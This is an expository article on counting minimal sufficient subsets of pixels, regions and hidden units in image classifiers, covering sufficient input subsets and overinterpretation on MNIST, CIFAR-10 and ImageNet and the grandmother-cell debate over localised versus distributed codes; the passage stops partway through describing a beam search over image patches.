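# How many features an image classifier needs: minimal sufficient subsets, and whether neural representations are distributed or localised

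## What is counted, and what "distributed" and "localised" mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers by simple arithmetic, using weights learned from labelled pictures. The first layer receives the picture's pixel values, the last layer gives each class a score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

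Much of this machinery is dispensable for any one prediction. Researchers have measured how much by blanking out pixels, or overwriting numbers inside the network, and counting how many must be left intact to keep the label the same. The counts are often small. Some researchers have taken them as evidence on an older question from psychology and neuroscience, which is whether a network, living or artificial, stores knowledge of a thing in a few dedicated cells or spreads it over many. How far a count bears on that question depends on what the experimenters counted, which varies considerably between experiments.

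### Sufficient, minimal and smallest subsets

We write the classifier as f(x) = g(F(x)), where x is the image, F(x) is a list of n features, and g, the readout, is the part of the network that turns those features into a class. A feature is anything an experimenter can keep or mask. If the features are pixels or image regions, F lists them and g is the whole network. If they are hidden units, F is the network up to some inner layer and g is the rest. A unit is one coordinate of that layer's activation vector, the list of numbers the layer produces. Convolutional layers apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image, so the natural feature there is one detector's outputs at all positions, called a filter or feature map. A feature can also be a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted combination of units.

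Masking a feature means replacing its value with a fixed or sampled one, so that the original value no longer informs the prediction. Let S be the set of features that the experimenter keeps, and let z supply values for all the others. S is sufficient for the image x if

$$g(F(x)_S;\ z_{\bar S}) = f(x),$$

that is, if the readout still gives the original class. The full set of features always passes this test, so the interest lies in small sets. A sufficient subset is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. It is 1-minimal if it stops being sufficient on losing any single feature. It is a smallest subset if no sufficient subset has fewer features. The vocabulary varies: Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write "subset-minimal" and "cardinally minimal" for minimal and smallest, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*,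 write "locally minimal" for 1-minimal.

A toy example with four units shows how these notions can differ. Units A, B, C and D add +3, +2, +2 and −4 to a class's margin, which is its lead over the strongest rival class. A masked unit adds 0. The prediction counts as kept if the margin is at least 3, the margin of the intact network.

| Units kept | Sufficient (margin) | Not sufficient (margin) |
|---|---|---|
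| 0 | | nothing kept (0) |
| 1 | A (3) | B (2), C (2), D (−4) |
| 2 | AB (5), AC (5), BC (4) | AD (−1), BD (−2), CD (−2) |
| 3 | ABC (7) | ABD (1), ACD (1), BCD (0) |
| 4 | ABCD (3) | |

Six of the sixteen subsets are sufficient, and two of those are minimal: {A} and {B, C}. They share no features and differ in size. This is redundancy, meaning that the same information is available from several subsets. {A} is sufficient but {A, D} is not, because D carries evidence against the class. Adding a feature can therefore make a sufficient subset insufficient.

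The table also shows that sufficient subsets are a poor guide to which units are necessary. Masking A alone in the intact network lowers the margin to 0, and masking B or C alone lowers it to 1. By the usual laboratory test, which knocks out one unit at a time, all three are necessary. Yet B and C together preserve the prediction without A, and A preserves it without B or C, so no unit belongs to every sufficient subset. Someone who found {A} and concluded that the network relies on one unit would be wrong about the intact network, where the prediction also fails without B.

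The size of the subset found also depends on the search procedure. Suppose a program tries to remove units A, B, C and D in that order, and removes each one only if the prediction stays the same. While D is present, removing A, B or C changes the prediction, so the program keeps them. It then removes D and stops with {A, B, C}, although {A} alone would be enough. A second pass in the same order ends at {B, C}, while one in reverse order ends at {A}. Hadad and colleagues show that repeated passes always reach a 1-minimal subset. This takes up to about n² tests, compared with n for a single pass.

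Even a 1-minimal subset can contain a much smaller sufficient subset. In a toy circuit from Hadad and colleagues, the output is the exclusive-or of several components, which equals 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. One component carries the correct answer, and two others carry identical copies of an irrelevant input, which cancel. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, but removing both copies leaves the first component, which gives the right answer alone. This cannot happen in the four-unit example, because its contributions add. If removing any one term makes the sum too low, every term must be positive, so removing more terms can only lower it further. The gap between 1-minimal and minimal comes from interactions between features, which are common in networks with many layers.

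### The choices behind a count

Six decisions can change the number an experiment reports, even for the same network and the same images.

- The features may be pixels, regions, units, filters or directions. Ten pixels and ten filters are hardly comparable: a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, while an inner layer may have a few hundred filters.
- A per-image subset has to work for one picture, a per-class subset for the pictures of one class, and a global subset for the whole dataset. Per-image subsets can be tiny and still differ from picture to picture, so that their union covers most of a layer.
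- Experimenters may search for a good subset or draw one at random. In the four-unit example a search finds a single unit that suffices, but a unit drawn at random suffices only one time in four, and a random pair one time in two.
- The test may ask for the same label or for a confidence threshold, a class probability that the masked input must still reach. If the toy example asked only for a margin above zero, B alone and C alone would suffice too.
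- The readout may stay fixed, or the experimenter may retrain it on the kept features. A fixed readout tests what the network as trained can do with them. A retrained one tests whether the information is there at all, since new weights can amplify a unit to which the original readout gave little.
- Something has to fill the masked places. Suppose the fill is each unit's average contribution, and that this is −2 for D and 0 for the others. Then A alone gives a margin of 1 and fails, and the smallest subsets have two units.

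*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier methods into three families by how they fill in the features outside the subset. Some insert a fixed baseline, such as black pixels or zero activations. Others sample values from a distribution and require the label to stay the same with high probability. The strictest require the label to stay the same for every possible fill within some range. A subset can pass the baseline test and fail the strictest one, so a count that uses a single baseline is the most lenient of the three kinds, unless the baseline is an unlucky choice.

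Scope also affects the search for a minimal subset. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that sufficiency for one image is not monotone (unit D is an example), so removing features one at a time may miss a minimal subset. They also proved that sufficiency is monotone for global subsets if the fills are samples from the data that agree with the kept features. Keeping one more feature then never lowers the average agreement with the original predictions, roughly because extra information does not worsen a guess on average. Removing features one at a time therefore does end in a minimal subset. If a global subset must work for every input and every fill, there is exactly one minimal subset, and it contains every feature that ever makes a difference, which may be all of them.

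### Why the smallest subset is out of reach

A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels and therefore 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets of pixels, about 10²³⁶, which is too many to try. A shortcut exists for a perceptron, a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that one can rank the features by importance for the given image and test whether the top k are sufficient. This method fails in a network with several layers, because a feature's contribution depends on which others are present. For these networks, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Even checking one proposed subset against every possible fill is co-NP-complete.

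With a fixed fill, checking whether a subset is sufficient takes only one run of the network. Finding the smallest sufficient subset is much harder. Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved that this problem is NP-complete with a fixed fill, and that it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size, for any ε above zero. Keeping all n features already comes within a factor of n, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. Both results concern the worst case. A trained network classifying a real photograph may well be an easier case, and heuristics do find small subsets in practice, but we can't tell from a heuristic's output how close it is to the smallest possible size.

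Published counts are therefore usually upper bounds. If a search ends with 40 filters, those 40 suffice under that fill and that criterion, but the smallest sufficient subset could have only 12. In this respect, a small count is more reliable than a large one, which may only reflect a weak search.

### Localised, distributed and sparse codes

Researchers were asking how many cells it takes to represent a thing before modern classifiers existed. *Single Units and Sensation*, by the physiologist Horace Barlow (1972), is the classic statement of the view that it takes few. It sets out five "dogmas" about nerve cells and perception. According to one, the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the minimum number of active neurons. According to another, perceiving something means that a few high-level neurons, out of a very large stock, are active, each standing for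 a pattern of events about as complex as what a word names. The extreme version of this view already had a nickname, the "grandmother cell", a single neuron that stands for one's grandmother, which Jerry Lettvin had described to students at MIT around 1969.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the definitions that most later authors cite. In a local representation, one computing element stands for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each entity, and each element takes part in representing many entities. If a class engaged many units but none of them served any other class, its representation would not be distributed in their sense.

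Their case for distributed codes rested largely on generalisation. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections of the chimpanzee pattern, the change carries over to gorillas because the two patterns overlap. A network with one unit per animal needs an extra mechanism for this. They allowed for specialised brain areas, describing their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Mental images and sentence structures would occupy different modules, while two mental images would be different patterns in the same module. They also conceded that the two schemes can be hard to distinguish from outside, because when activation in a local scheme spreads from one unit to those for similar concepts, many units are active for each concept.

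Recordings from human patients revived the localist view. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight people who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, because of severe epilepsy. Of the 993 sites they recorded, each a single neuron or a small cluster, 132 responded to at least one picture. These sites responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures shown, and 51 of them responded consistently to different views of the same person, building, animal or object. One well-known site fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not for pictures of her with Brad Pitt, and had no significant response to most of the other 80 pictures. Another site responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

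The team still did not conclude that a single neuron codes for only one thing. Eight of the 51 sites responded to two different individuals or objects. If about ninety pictures were enough to find one that a given cell responds to, the cell probably also responds to others that the team did not show. They instead described the code as sparse and explicit, meaning that a very small number of neurons is enough to tell which person is in view.

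In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers drew the bolder conclusion that localist models deserve to be taken seriously as theories of the brain. He later restated this in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* as the view that some single neurons code for familiar categories (well-known people, objects and words). On this view, such a neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and recognition occurs when its firing passes a threshold.

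Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that a code is localist only relative to a chosen set of entities. In a well-known model of reading, each unit of the middle layer stands for one letter in one position. That layer is localist for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several units and each unit is used for many words. They also asked whether a particular tulip on McClelland's dining table would have its own neuron. Bowers answered that it would only if McClelland could tell it from other tulips, and that otherwise a general tulip neuron would be enough. This answers the objection that there are too few neurons for every possible experience, but it means the list of categories has to be settled separately for each observer. The problem is milder for an image classifier, because its list of classes is at least one natural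 choice of entities.

In their reply, Plaut and McClelland also make a distinction that bears directly on masking, between the activity that a stimulus evokes and the knowledge that produces it, which lies in the connections. If the one unit for "time" is deleted from the reading model, the model no longer recognises "time" as a word, however many units the letters activate. Establishing this kind of dependence requires intervention rather than recordings of activity alone.

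Sparse codes lie between the extremes, with few units active at a time but each taking part in several patterns. Plaut and McClelland cite estimates that a familiar item activates about two in every thousand neurons of the medial temporal lobe. The region has about a billion neurons, so each item would activate about two million, and each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 items. Activity is also sparse early in vision. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that only about 0.5% of the neurons sampled in the primary visual cortex of awake macaques responded to a given natural image at half their maximum or more, and that those few carried enough information to discriminate between complex images.

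Sparseness itself has two versions. A common index, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies in both ways, is

$$\text{sparseness} = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

The index equals 0 when all n responses are the same and 1 when only one differs from zero. It measures population sparseness if the r's are the responses of many units to one stimulus, and lifetime sparseness if they are one unit's responses to many stimuli. A per-image count of sufficient units resembles the population measure because it measures how few units are enough for one image. The count doesn't show whether those units are dedicated to the image's class, which depends on how they respond to all the other images.

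Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, define a local code by groups of one or more cells, each group corresponding to one distinct property of the stimulus, so "dedicated" can describe a group as well as a single cell. This definition suits classifiers, where the claim at issue usually concerns small groups. They add that a population of grandmother cells has to take its input from a distributed population below it, because N cells with one property each can distinguish at most N exclusive properties, while N on-off cells in combination have 2^N patterns. They also show that small samples can make a distributed code look local. In one fully distributed memory model, an experimenter who tested data for fewer than 10 or 20 people would find many neurons that each seemed dedicated to one person.

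An experimenter can show an artificial network every stimulus that matters. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, did this with small networks that sorted 500-bit patterns into ten classes. They counted a hidden unit as a local code only if its activations for one class were entirely separate from its activations for everything else. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units met this criterion. Training with 90% dropout, which silences a random nine-tenths of the layer at each step, raised the average number of such units from about 18 to about 74, or several per class. The same research programme later applied its tests for grandmother cells to a large vision network. This kind of selectivity differs from sufficiency, because the readout may give a perfectly selective unit hardly any weight.

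All these definitions rest on the assumption that the single cell or unit is the right place to look, which fails under superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes superposition as a network storing more concepts than it has units, as overlapping directions in activation space.

### Few pixels and few units

In work on images, "local" can also mean confined to one part of the picture, and the two meanings are easily confused. A classifier might recognise a zebra from a patch of stripes and keep its answer when the rest of the picture is blank. The evidence is then spatially local, but the network's response to that patch may still be distributed across every unit of a layer. Conversely, a single unit might add up greenness over the entire picture and represent the class "meadow" on its own, so that the code is localised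 even though the evidence is spread out.

A convolutional layer with 512 filters on a 7 by 7 grid of positions holds 25,088 numbers. Keeping one filter and masking the rest leaves 49 numbers, one from each position. Keeping one position instead leaves 512, one from each filter. Masking filters tests how few of them are enough to identify the class, while masking positions tests how little of the image's area is enough. A network may do well on one test and badly on the other.

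## Pixels: sufficient input subsets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Pixels are the easiest features to count, because an experimenter can mask them without examining the network's internals. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) introduced a search for small sufficient sets of pixels, called sufficient input subsets (SIS). The search handles one image at a time and needs only the network's output probabilities.

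### How the search works

Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives to the class it predicts for the image x, and let τ be the confidence threshold. The search applies only to images with f(x) ≥ τ. Masking replaces a pixel with its average value over the dataset, on the reasoning that an average input should not point to any particular class. The search has three stages.

1. *Backward selection.* Starting from the whole image, mask each remaining pixel on its own, note the confidence, and put the pixel back. Then permanently mask the pixel whose loss leaves the confidence highest. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
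2. *Rebuilding.* Starting from the fully masked image, restore pixels in reverse order, so that the last one masked comes back first. Stop as soon as the confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the subset.
3. *Collecting.* Mask that subset for good and repeat the first two stages on the other pixels, to find a second subset that shares no pixel with the first. Go on until the pixels that remain, taken together, no longer reach τ.

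Backward selection is slow. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the first round takes 784 runs of the network, the second takes 783, and all the rounds together take 307,720.

In the four-unit example from the previous section, with a required margin of 3, backward selection masks D first, because losing D raises the margin from 3 to 7. It then masks B and C, and A last. Rebuilding restores A, reaches 3 and stops, so the first subset is {A}, which is also the smallest. The third stage masks A and tests B, C and D together. Their margin is 0, so the search ends, even though B and C without D would reach 4. The number of disjoint subsets that SIS reports for an image is therefore a lower bound on the number that exist. Carter and colleagues describe the collection as complete, but they prove only that masking all of it brings the confidence below τ.

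They also prove that each subset is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one pixel brings the confidence below τ. Suppose rebuilding stops at a subset S after adding pixel i. Without i, the confidence was still below τ. Backward selection had removed i from S because removing any other pixel would have left the confidence no higher, so removing any other pixel also brings it below τ. S need not be minimal, however, because removing several pixels at once could still leave the confidence at or above τ.

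The sweep continues to a blank image because stopping when the confidence first drops below τ can leave a much larger subset than necessary. Carter and colleagues show this with a 9 from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28. Their small convolutional network classified 99.1% of the MNIST test images correctly, and they set τ at 0.7. As backward selection removed pixels from the 9, the confidence fell below 0.7, rose above it again as more pixels were removed, and only later fell for good. Stopping at the first drop would have given a large subset with a probability of 0.700 for the digit 9, while the full sweep gave a much smaller subset with a probability of 0.704.

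A dip like this means that at some point removing any single pixel lowers the classifier's confidence, but removing several together does not, as in the exclusive-or circuit of the previous section.

### Subsets of handwritten digits

Almost all MNIST test images met the 0.7 threshold, and Carter and colleagues collected the disjoint subsets for each one that did. They chart the number of subsets per image for each digit, but do not report the average number or size of the subsets. Bassan and colleagues reran SIS in 2025 to compare it with their own method, which trains networks to identify sufficient pixels. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, the SIS subsets averaged 2.35% of the image, or about 18 of the 784 pixels.

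The 18 pixels are not enough under every reasonable fill. When Bassan and colleagues set all the other pixels to zero, only 46.1% of the SIS subsets still gave the original label. It is unclear why so few did, because a SIS subset is sufficient by construction under the fill used in the search, and they also describe masking MNIST images with black.

In the original study, Carter and colleagues grouped the subsets for the digit 4 by pixel position and found eight clusters. One consists of parallel slanted lines, a pattern that they say never occurs in other digits. They then trained a multilayer perceptron, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. Its accuracy of 98.3% was nearly as high as the convolutional network's, but most clusters contained subsets from only one of the two networks. The convolutional network's subsets were connected strokes from a small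 part of the digit, while the perceptron's were pixels scattered all over it. A subset that was sufficient for one network was usually not sufficient for the other.

Results on DNA give some independent evidence that the search can recover a real pattern. Carter and colleagues also ran it on 422 networks that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know the short sequences that many of these proteins recognise, which allows a check that isn't possible with photographs. The SIS subsets matched these sequences more closely than subsets of letters from competing explanation methods did.

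### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the method to natural images in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They began with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, ship and bird. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels (1,024 in total), and they masked all three colour values of a pixel together. They tested three convolutional networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, and raised the threshold to 0.99. Between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 test images met this threshold, depending on the network. The mean sufficient subset was 2.36% of the image for ResNet20, 2.53% for ResNet18 and 2.18% for VGG16, or between 22 and 26 pixels.

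ImageNet photographs are too large for the original search. The network Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 89,401 in total, and one sweep of an image that size would need about four billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore devised a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates for every pixel at once how the confidence would change if that pixel faded slightly towards the fill. It then masks together the 100 pixels whose loss should leave the confidence highest, according to these estimates. A sweep takes about 900 gradient computations, and the team could process 32 images in one to two minutes.

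These shortcuts are less accurate than the exhaustive search because masking a pixel is too large a change for a gradient to describe reliably, and because the estimates ignore interactions among the 100 pixels in a block. The rebuilding stage runs the network on the restored pixels, so every subset it returns is sufficient. But the subset need not be 1-minimal, and it may well be larger than the one the exhaustive search would find.

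With this method and a threshold of 0.9, the mean subset for Inception v3 was 9.14% of the image, or about 8,170 pixels. That average covers the 23,080 validation images that the network classified with at least 90% confidence. Subset size varied widely between classes. The mean was 40.0% of the pixels for images that the network labelled "English foxhound" and 1.1% for those labelled "bearskin", the tall fur hat.

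The table compares these counts with those from the 2025 rerun. The last row assumes that the ResNet50 images were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for that network.

| Dataset | Network | Search | Mean subset | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | two hidden layers | SIS, 2025 rerun | 2.35% | 18 of 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | SIS, threshold 0.99 | 2.36% | 24 of 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | SIS, threshold 0.99 | 2.53% | 26 of 1,024 |
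| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | SIS, threshold 0.99 | 2.18% | 22 of 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | SIS, 2025 rerun | 0.87% | 9 of 1,024 |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | Batched Gradient SIS, threshold 0.9 | 9.14% | 8,170 of 89,401 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | SIS, 2025 rerun | 0.15% | 75 of 50,176 |

The table shows ImageNet pictures needing a larger share of their pixels than CIFAR-10 pictures, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the thresholds, searches, networks and number of rival classes all differ. The lower threshold on ImageNet should make subsets smaller and the rougher search should make them larger, but nobody has measured the size of either effect. In the 2025 figures the order is reversed, with ImageNet subsets taking up the smaller share. For that rerun, Bassan and colleagues selected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures showing an object against a white background, and kept the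 background white. Masking such a picture removes less than masking an ordinary photograph.

Even two ImageNet counts, measured as shares of the image, can differ by a factor of about 60. Only the three CIFAR-10 rows from 2020 share a dataset, a threshold and a search method, and their counts hardly differ between networks. Carter and colleagues decline to rank even those networks, because a probability of 0.99 does not mean the same thing in each.

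Calibrating the networks illustrates the problem. Calibration rescales the class scores so that a network's confidence matches how often it is correct, without changing any prediction. After calibration, the mean subset grew to 2.94% of the pixels for ResNet20 and 3.54% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew to 8.26%, or about 85 pixels, but only 23 test images reached the threshold, down from 9,048. A confidence threshold that sounds strict may therefore be lenient for one network and almost unreachable for another.

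### Evidence in the wrong places

Carter and colleagues focused more on which pixels the subsets contained than on how many. On CIFAR-10, the pixels look like scattered coloured dots. On ImageNet, they often lie outside the labelled object. The subset for a picture labelled "pizza" traced the plate and the table behind it, the one for "giant panda" included bamboo, and the one for "traffic light" was a patch of sky.

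Overinterpretation occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to a person. Overfitting lowers accuracy on test images, but overinterpretation may not, because the test images can contain the same patterns as the training images. For example, if doctors photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler in both sets, a classifier can rely on the ruler and still score well.

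The positions of the pixels in a sufficient subset are limited evidence of which parts of an image the network relies on. In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, the subsets were concentrated along the borders, and Carter and colleagues concluded that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. But the search itself can push pixels to the edge. ResNet20's subsets on CIFAR-10 clustered along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties between equally dispensable pixels, and with random tie-breaking the cluster moved to the centre. Batched Gradient SIS also gave edge-heavy subsets on CIFAR-10, even when it removed one pixel at a time. Carter and colleagues reply that all these subsets are valid, since the network classifies each of them confidently. This shows that the subsets are sufficient, but not that the network relies on the borders when it classifies the whole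 photograph, because a different search might have found an equally good subset in the middle.

Four participants each classified 100 CIFAR-10 images reduced to the 5% of pixels that survived longest in backward selection. Their accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing. It rose to 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them, while people classify whole images with roughly 94% accuracy. Colour probably helped at 5%, since blue suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird. The networks, without retraining, classified 5% subsets chosen the same way about as accurately as whole images.

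### Chosen pixels, random pixels and retraining

To check whether any 5% of the pixels would work as well, Carter and colleagues compared the chosen pixels with the same number of random ones. They also trained new networks from scratch on the sparse images, to see whether the pixels carry information that holds across the dataset or only trigger a quirk of one network. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The sparse images keep 5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 (51 pixels) and 10% on ImageNet (5,018 for ResNet50 and 8,940 for Inception v3).

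| Training and test images | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Inception v3, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 77.2 | 76.1 |
| Trained on whole images, tested on chosen pixels | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 73.9 | 45.1 |
| Trained on whole images, tested on random pixels | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
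| Trained and tested on chosen pixels | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| Trained and tested on random pixels | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 | 55.7 |

The performance of a network trained on whole images depends heavily on which pixels it is given. With random pixels, the CIFAR-10 networks do no better than guessing, and the ImageNet networks do barely better. With pixels chosen by backward selection, the CIFAR-10 networks are on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident than they are with the whole image. This can happen because backward selection removes the evidence against the class first, as in the toy unit D.

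Carter and colleagues rely most on the results from retrained networks. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet after training on a tenth of each image, only about 6 points below its accuracy on whole images. They conclude that the sparse subsets are valid statistical patterns in the benchmark that generalise from training to test images, and that training a network for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

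Part of this result may come from how the pixels were chosen. A trained network selected them separately for each image, including test images, based on which pixels best supported its own prediction, so the pattern of surviving pixels can encode that prediction. Carter and colleagues ran the selection on the predicted class instead of the true one, so that the pixels could not reveal the right answer for an image that the network got wrong. This keeps the true label from leaking into the sparse images, but the first network's prediction can still leak.

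Their experiments across architectures fit this explanation well. ResNet20 networks scored 92.5% when trained and tested on whole CIFAR-10 images, but 94.9% when they learned from only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 had chosen. This almost exactly matched the ResNet18's own score. VGG16 networks also scored 94.9% on the ResNet18's pixels, while ResNet18 networks fell from 95.2% on whole images to 92.5% on pixels that a ResNet20 had chosen. In each case, accuracy followed the network that picked the pixels. Carter and colleagues read this as a sign that the signal does not depend on the architecture, but we would also expect it if the new networks were learning to recover the first network's answer.

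The ImageNet results hint at something similar. Inception v3 had higher top-5 accuracy when it was trained on random pixels (85.4%) than on chosen ones (83.7%). Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring ones. The chosen pixels favour the first network's top class and seem to lose information about the other high-scoring classes.

The choice of random pixels cannot reveal a classifier's prediction, so the last row of the table is a cleaner measure of the information in the benchmark images. After retraining, 51 randomly placed pixels are enough to classify half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 64.5% of ImageNet. The ImageNet images are highly redundant, in the terms of the previous section, which helps explain the second figure. A random tenth of a 299 by 299 photograph has as many pixels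 as a complete picture of about 95 by 95, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

The comparison also shows that retraining the readout, here the whole network, can greatly increase accuracy. Given a random tenth of the pixels, Inception v3 has an accuracy of 0.75% without retraining and 64.5% with it. The information was present in both cases, but the original network could not use it in that form. Retraining also produces a different classifier. ResNet20 networks trained on chosen pixels classified only 21.0% of whole CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so their success on the chosen pixels does not show which pixels the original networks used.

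### Different networks need different pixels

Other networks that have not trained on the chosen pixels classify them poorly. Carter and colleagues took the 5% subsets that one ResNet18 had classified with 94.8% accuracy and tested three other networks on them, all trained on whole images. A second ResNet18, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights, classified 25.8% of the subsets correctly, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 badly underdetermines the classification rule, since networks with almost the same accuracy respond to different patterns.

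The number of possible subsets may also contribute. There are roughly 10⁵¹ ways to choose 26 pixels out of 1,024, and SIS searches among them for one that a particular network scores highly. Some of what it finds may be peculiar to that network and its response to a mostly blank picture, which is one reason to ask whether blank masking is a fair test. Carter and colleagues contrast their subsets with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network, because SIS leaves the surviving pixels unchanged. The contrast is only partial, because choosing which pixels survive can also create patterns that the photograph does not show. A network trained to resist adversarial examples still gave confident answers on sparse subsets that looked like nonsense.

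Two changes made the subsets larger. The first was to combine several networks into an ensemble and average their class scores. This probably works because a subset that is sufficient for one network is insufficient for most of the others, so the average reaches the threshold only when the image keeps enough pixels for several of them to give the class a high score. In the examples that Carter and colleagues show, the ensemble's subset includes pixels from its members' subsets.

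The second was input dropout, which sets a random fifth of the pixels to zero during training and testing. The sufficient subsets grew, and accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by between 1 and 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and other damage, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points.

Larger subsets are only weak evidence of less overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues infer the link from people recognising more when they see more pixels, but their human test compared subsets of 5%, 30% and 50% of pixels. The subsets of single networks averaged between 2% and 3% before calibration, well below the range in which people could recognise much, so a subset can grow from 2% to 4% without becoming more meaningful to a person. The better accuracy on damaged images is stronger evidence that input dropout helps.

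On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, misclassified images had smaller subsets on average than correctly classified ones at every threshold tested. A later study that counted image regions instead of pixels found the opposite. Lower confidence does not explain the smaller pixel subsets. The networks were less confident about the images they misclassified, so removing fewer pixels should have brought confidence below the threshold, leaving larger subsets. Carter and colleagues suggest that mistakes often rest on a small, spurious pattern. The difference in averages does not by itself show that subset size can reliably identify individual errors.

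### Later checks, and the step from pixels to units

The ResNets, VGG16 and Inception v3 used in these experiments are convolutional networks designed in the mid-2010s. Carter and colleagues also tested one vision transformer, a type of model that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. It reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and they show an example subset that looks just as meaningless, but they don't report an average subset size. The 2025 rerun by Bassan and colleagues confirms that SIS finds very small subsets, but it used ResNet18 and ResNet50, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for newer designs. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretations of Machine Learning and Their Application to Therapeutic Design*, Carter (2023) still hypothesised that overinterpretation comes from degenerate signals in the training data.

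If the hypothesis is right, the small subsets mainly reflect the datasets. They would show that a classifier can score well on a benchmark by using a few statistically helpful pixels, whatever goes on inside it. They don't measure how many hidden units represent a class. For example, replacing any hidden unit in a trained network with ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the original's outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged for every possible image, masked or not. SIS depends only on the output, so it returns the same pixels for both networks, even though the second uses ten units where the first uses one.

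A few pixels can affect many units. In the MNIST network of Carter and colleagues, the first layer applies 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, so an interior pixel feeds into nine positions of every feature map, or 288 values. The second layer, with 64 filters of the same size, widens this to 1,600 values. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small block, and each of the 128 units in the next hidden layer can draw on all the values that remain. Eighteen pixels can therefore change the activity of the whole hidden layer. Whether they do, and how many of the 128 units the prediction needs, depends on the learned weights, and finding out requires masking the units themselves.

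## Image regions: several sufficient regions per image, and differences between architectures

Masking whole regions of a photograph instead of single pixels leaves far fewer subsets to search. This makes it practical to look for several sufficient subsets in one image and to repeat the search on a dozen or more networks. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided ImageNet photographs into a 7 by 7 grid and kept or masked whole squares, called patches. The 49 patches have 2⁴⁹ subsets, about 560 trillion, so the search still needs guidance.

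### Searching a grid of 49 patches

Shitole and colleagues counted a region (a set of patches) as sufficient if the network's confidence in its original class was at least 90% of its confidence on the whole photograph. This threshold varies between images, whereas SIS uses one fixed probability for all of them. If the network gives the class a probability of 0.8 on the whole photograph, a region has to reach 0.72, but if it gives 0.4, a region only has to reach 0.36. In the main experiments, they replaced the masked patches with black.

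They used a beam search, which develops several candidate regions side by side. The number of candidates, w, is the width of the beam.

1. Compute a heatmap, which estimates how important each patch is to the predicted class. Start w regions, each containing one of the w most important patches.
2. Extend every region in 15 ways, by adding in turn each of the 15 most important patches that it lacks.
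3. Run the network on all 15w extended regions and keep the w with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the regions reach the 90% threshold.

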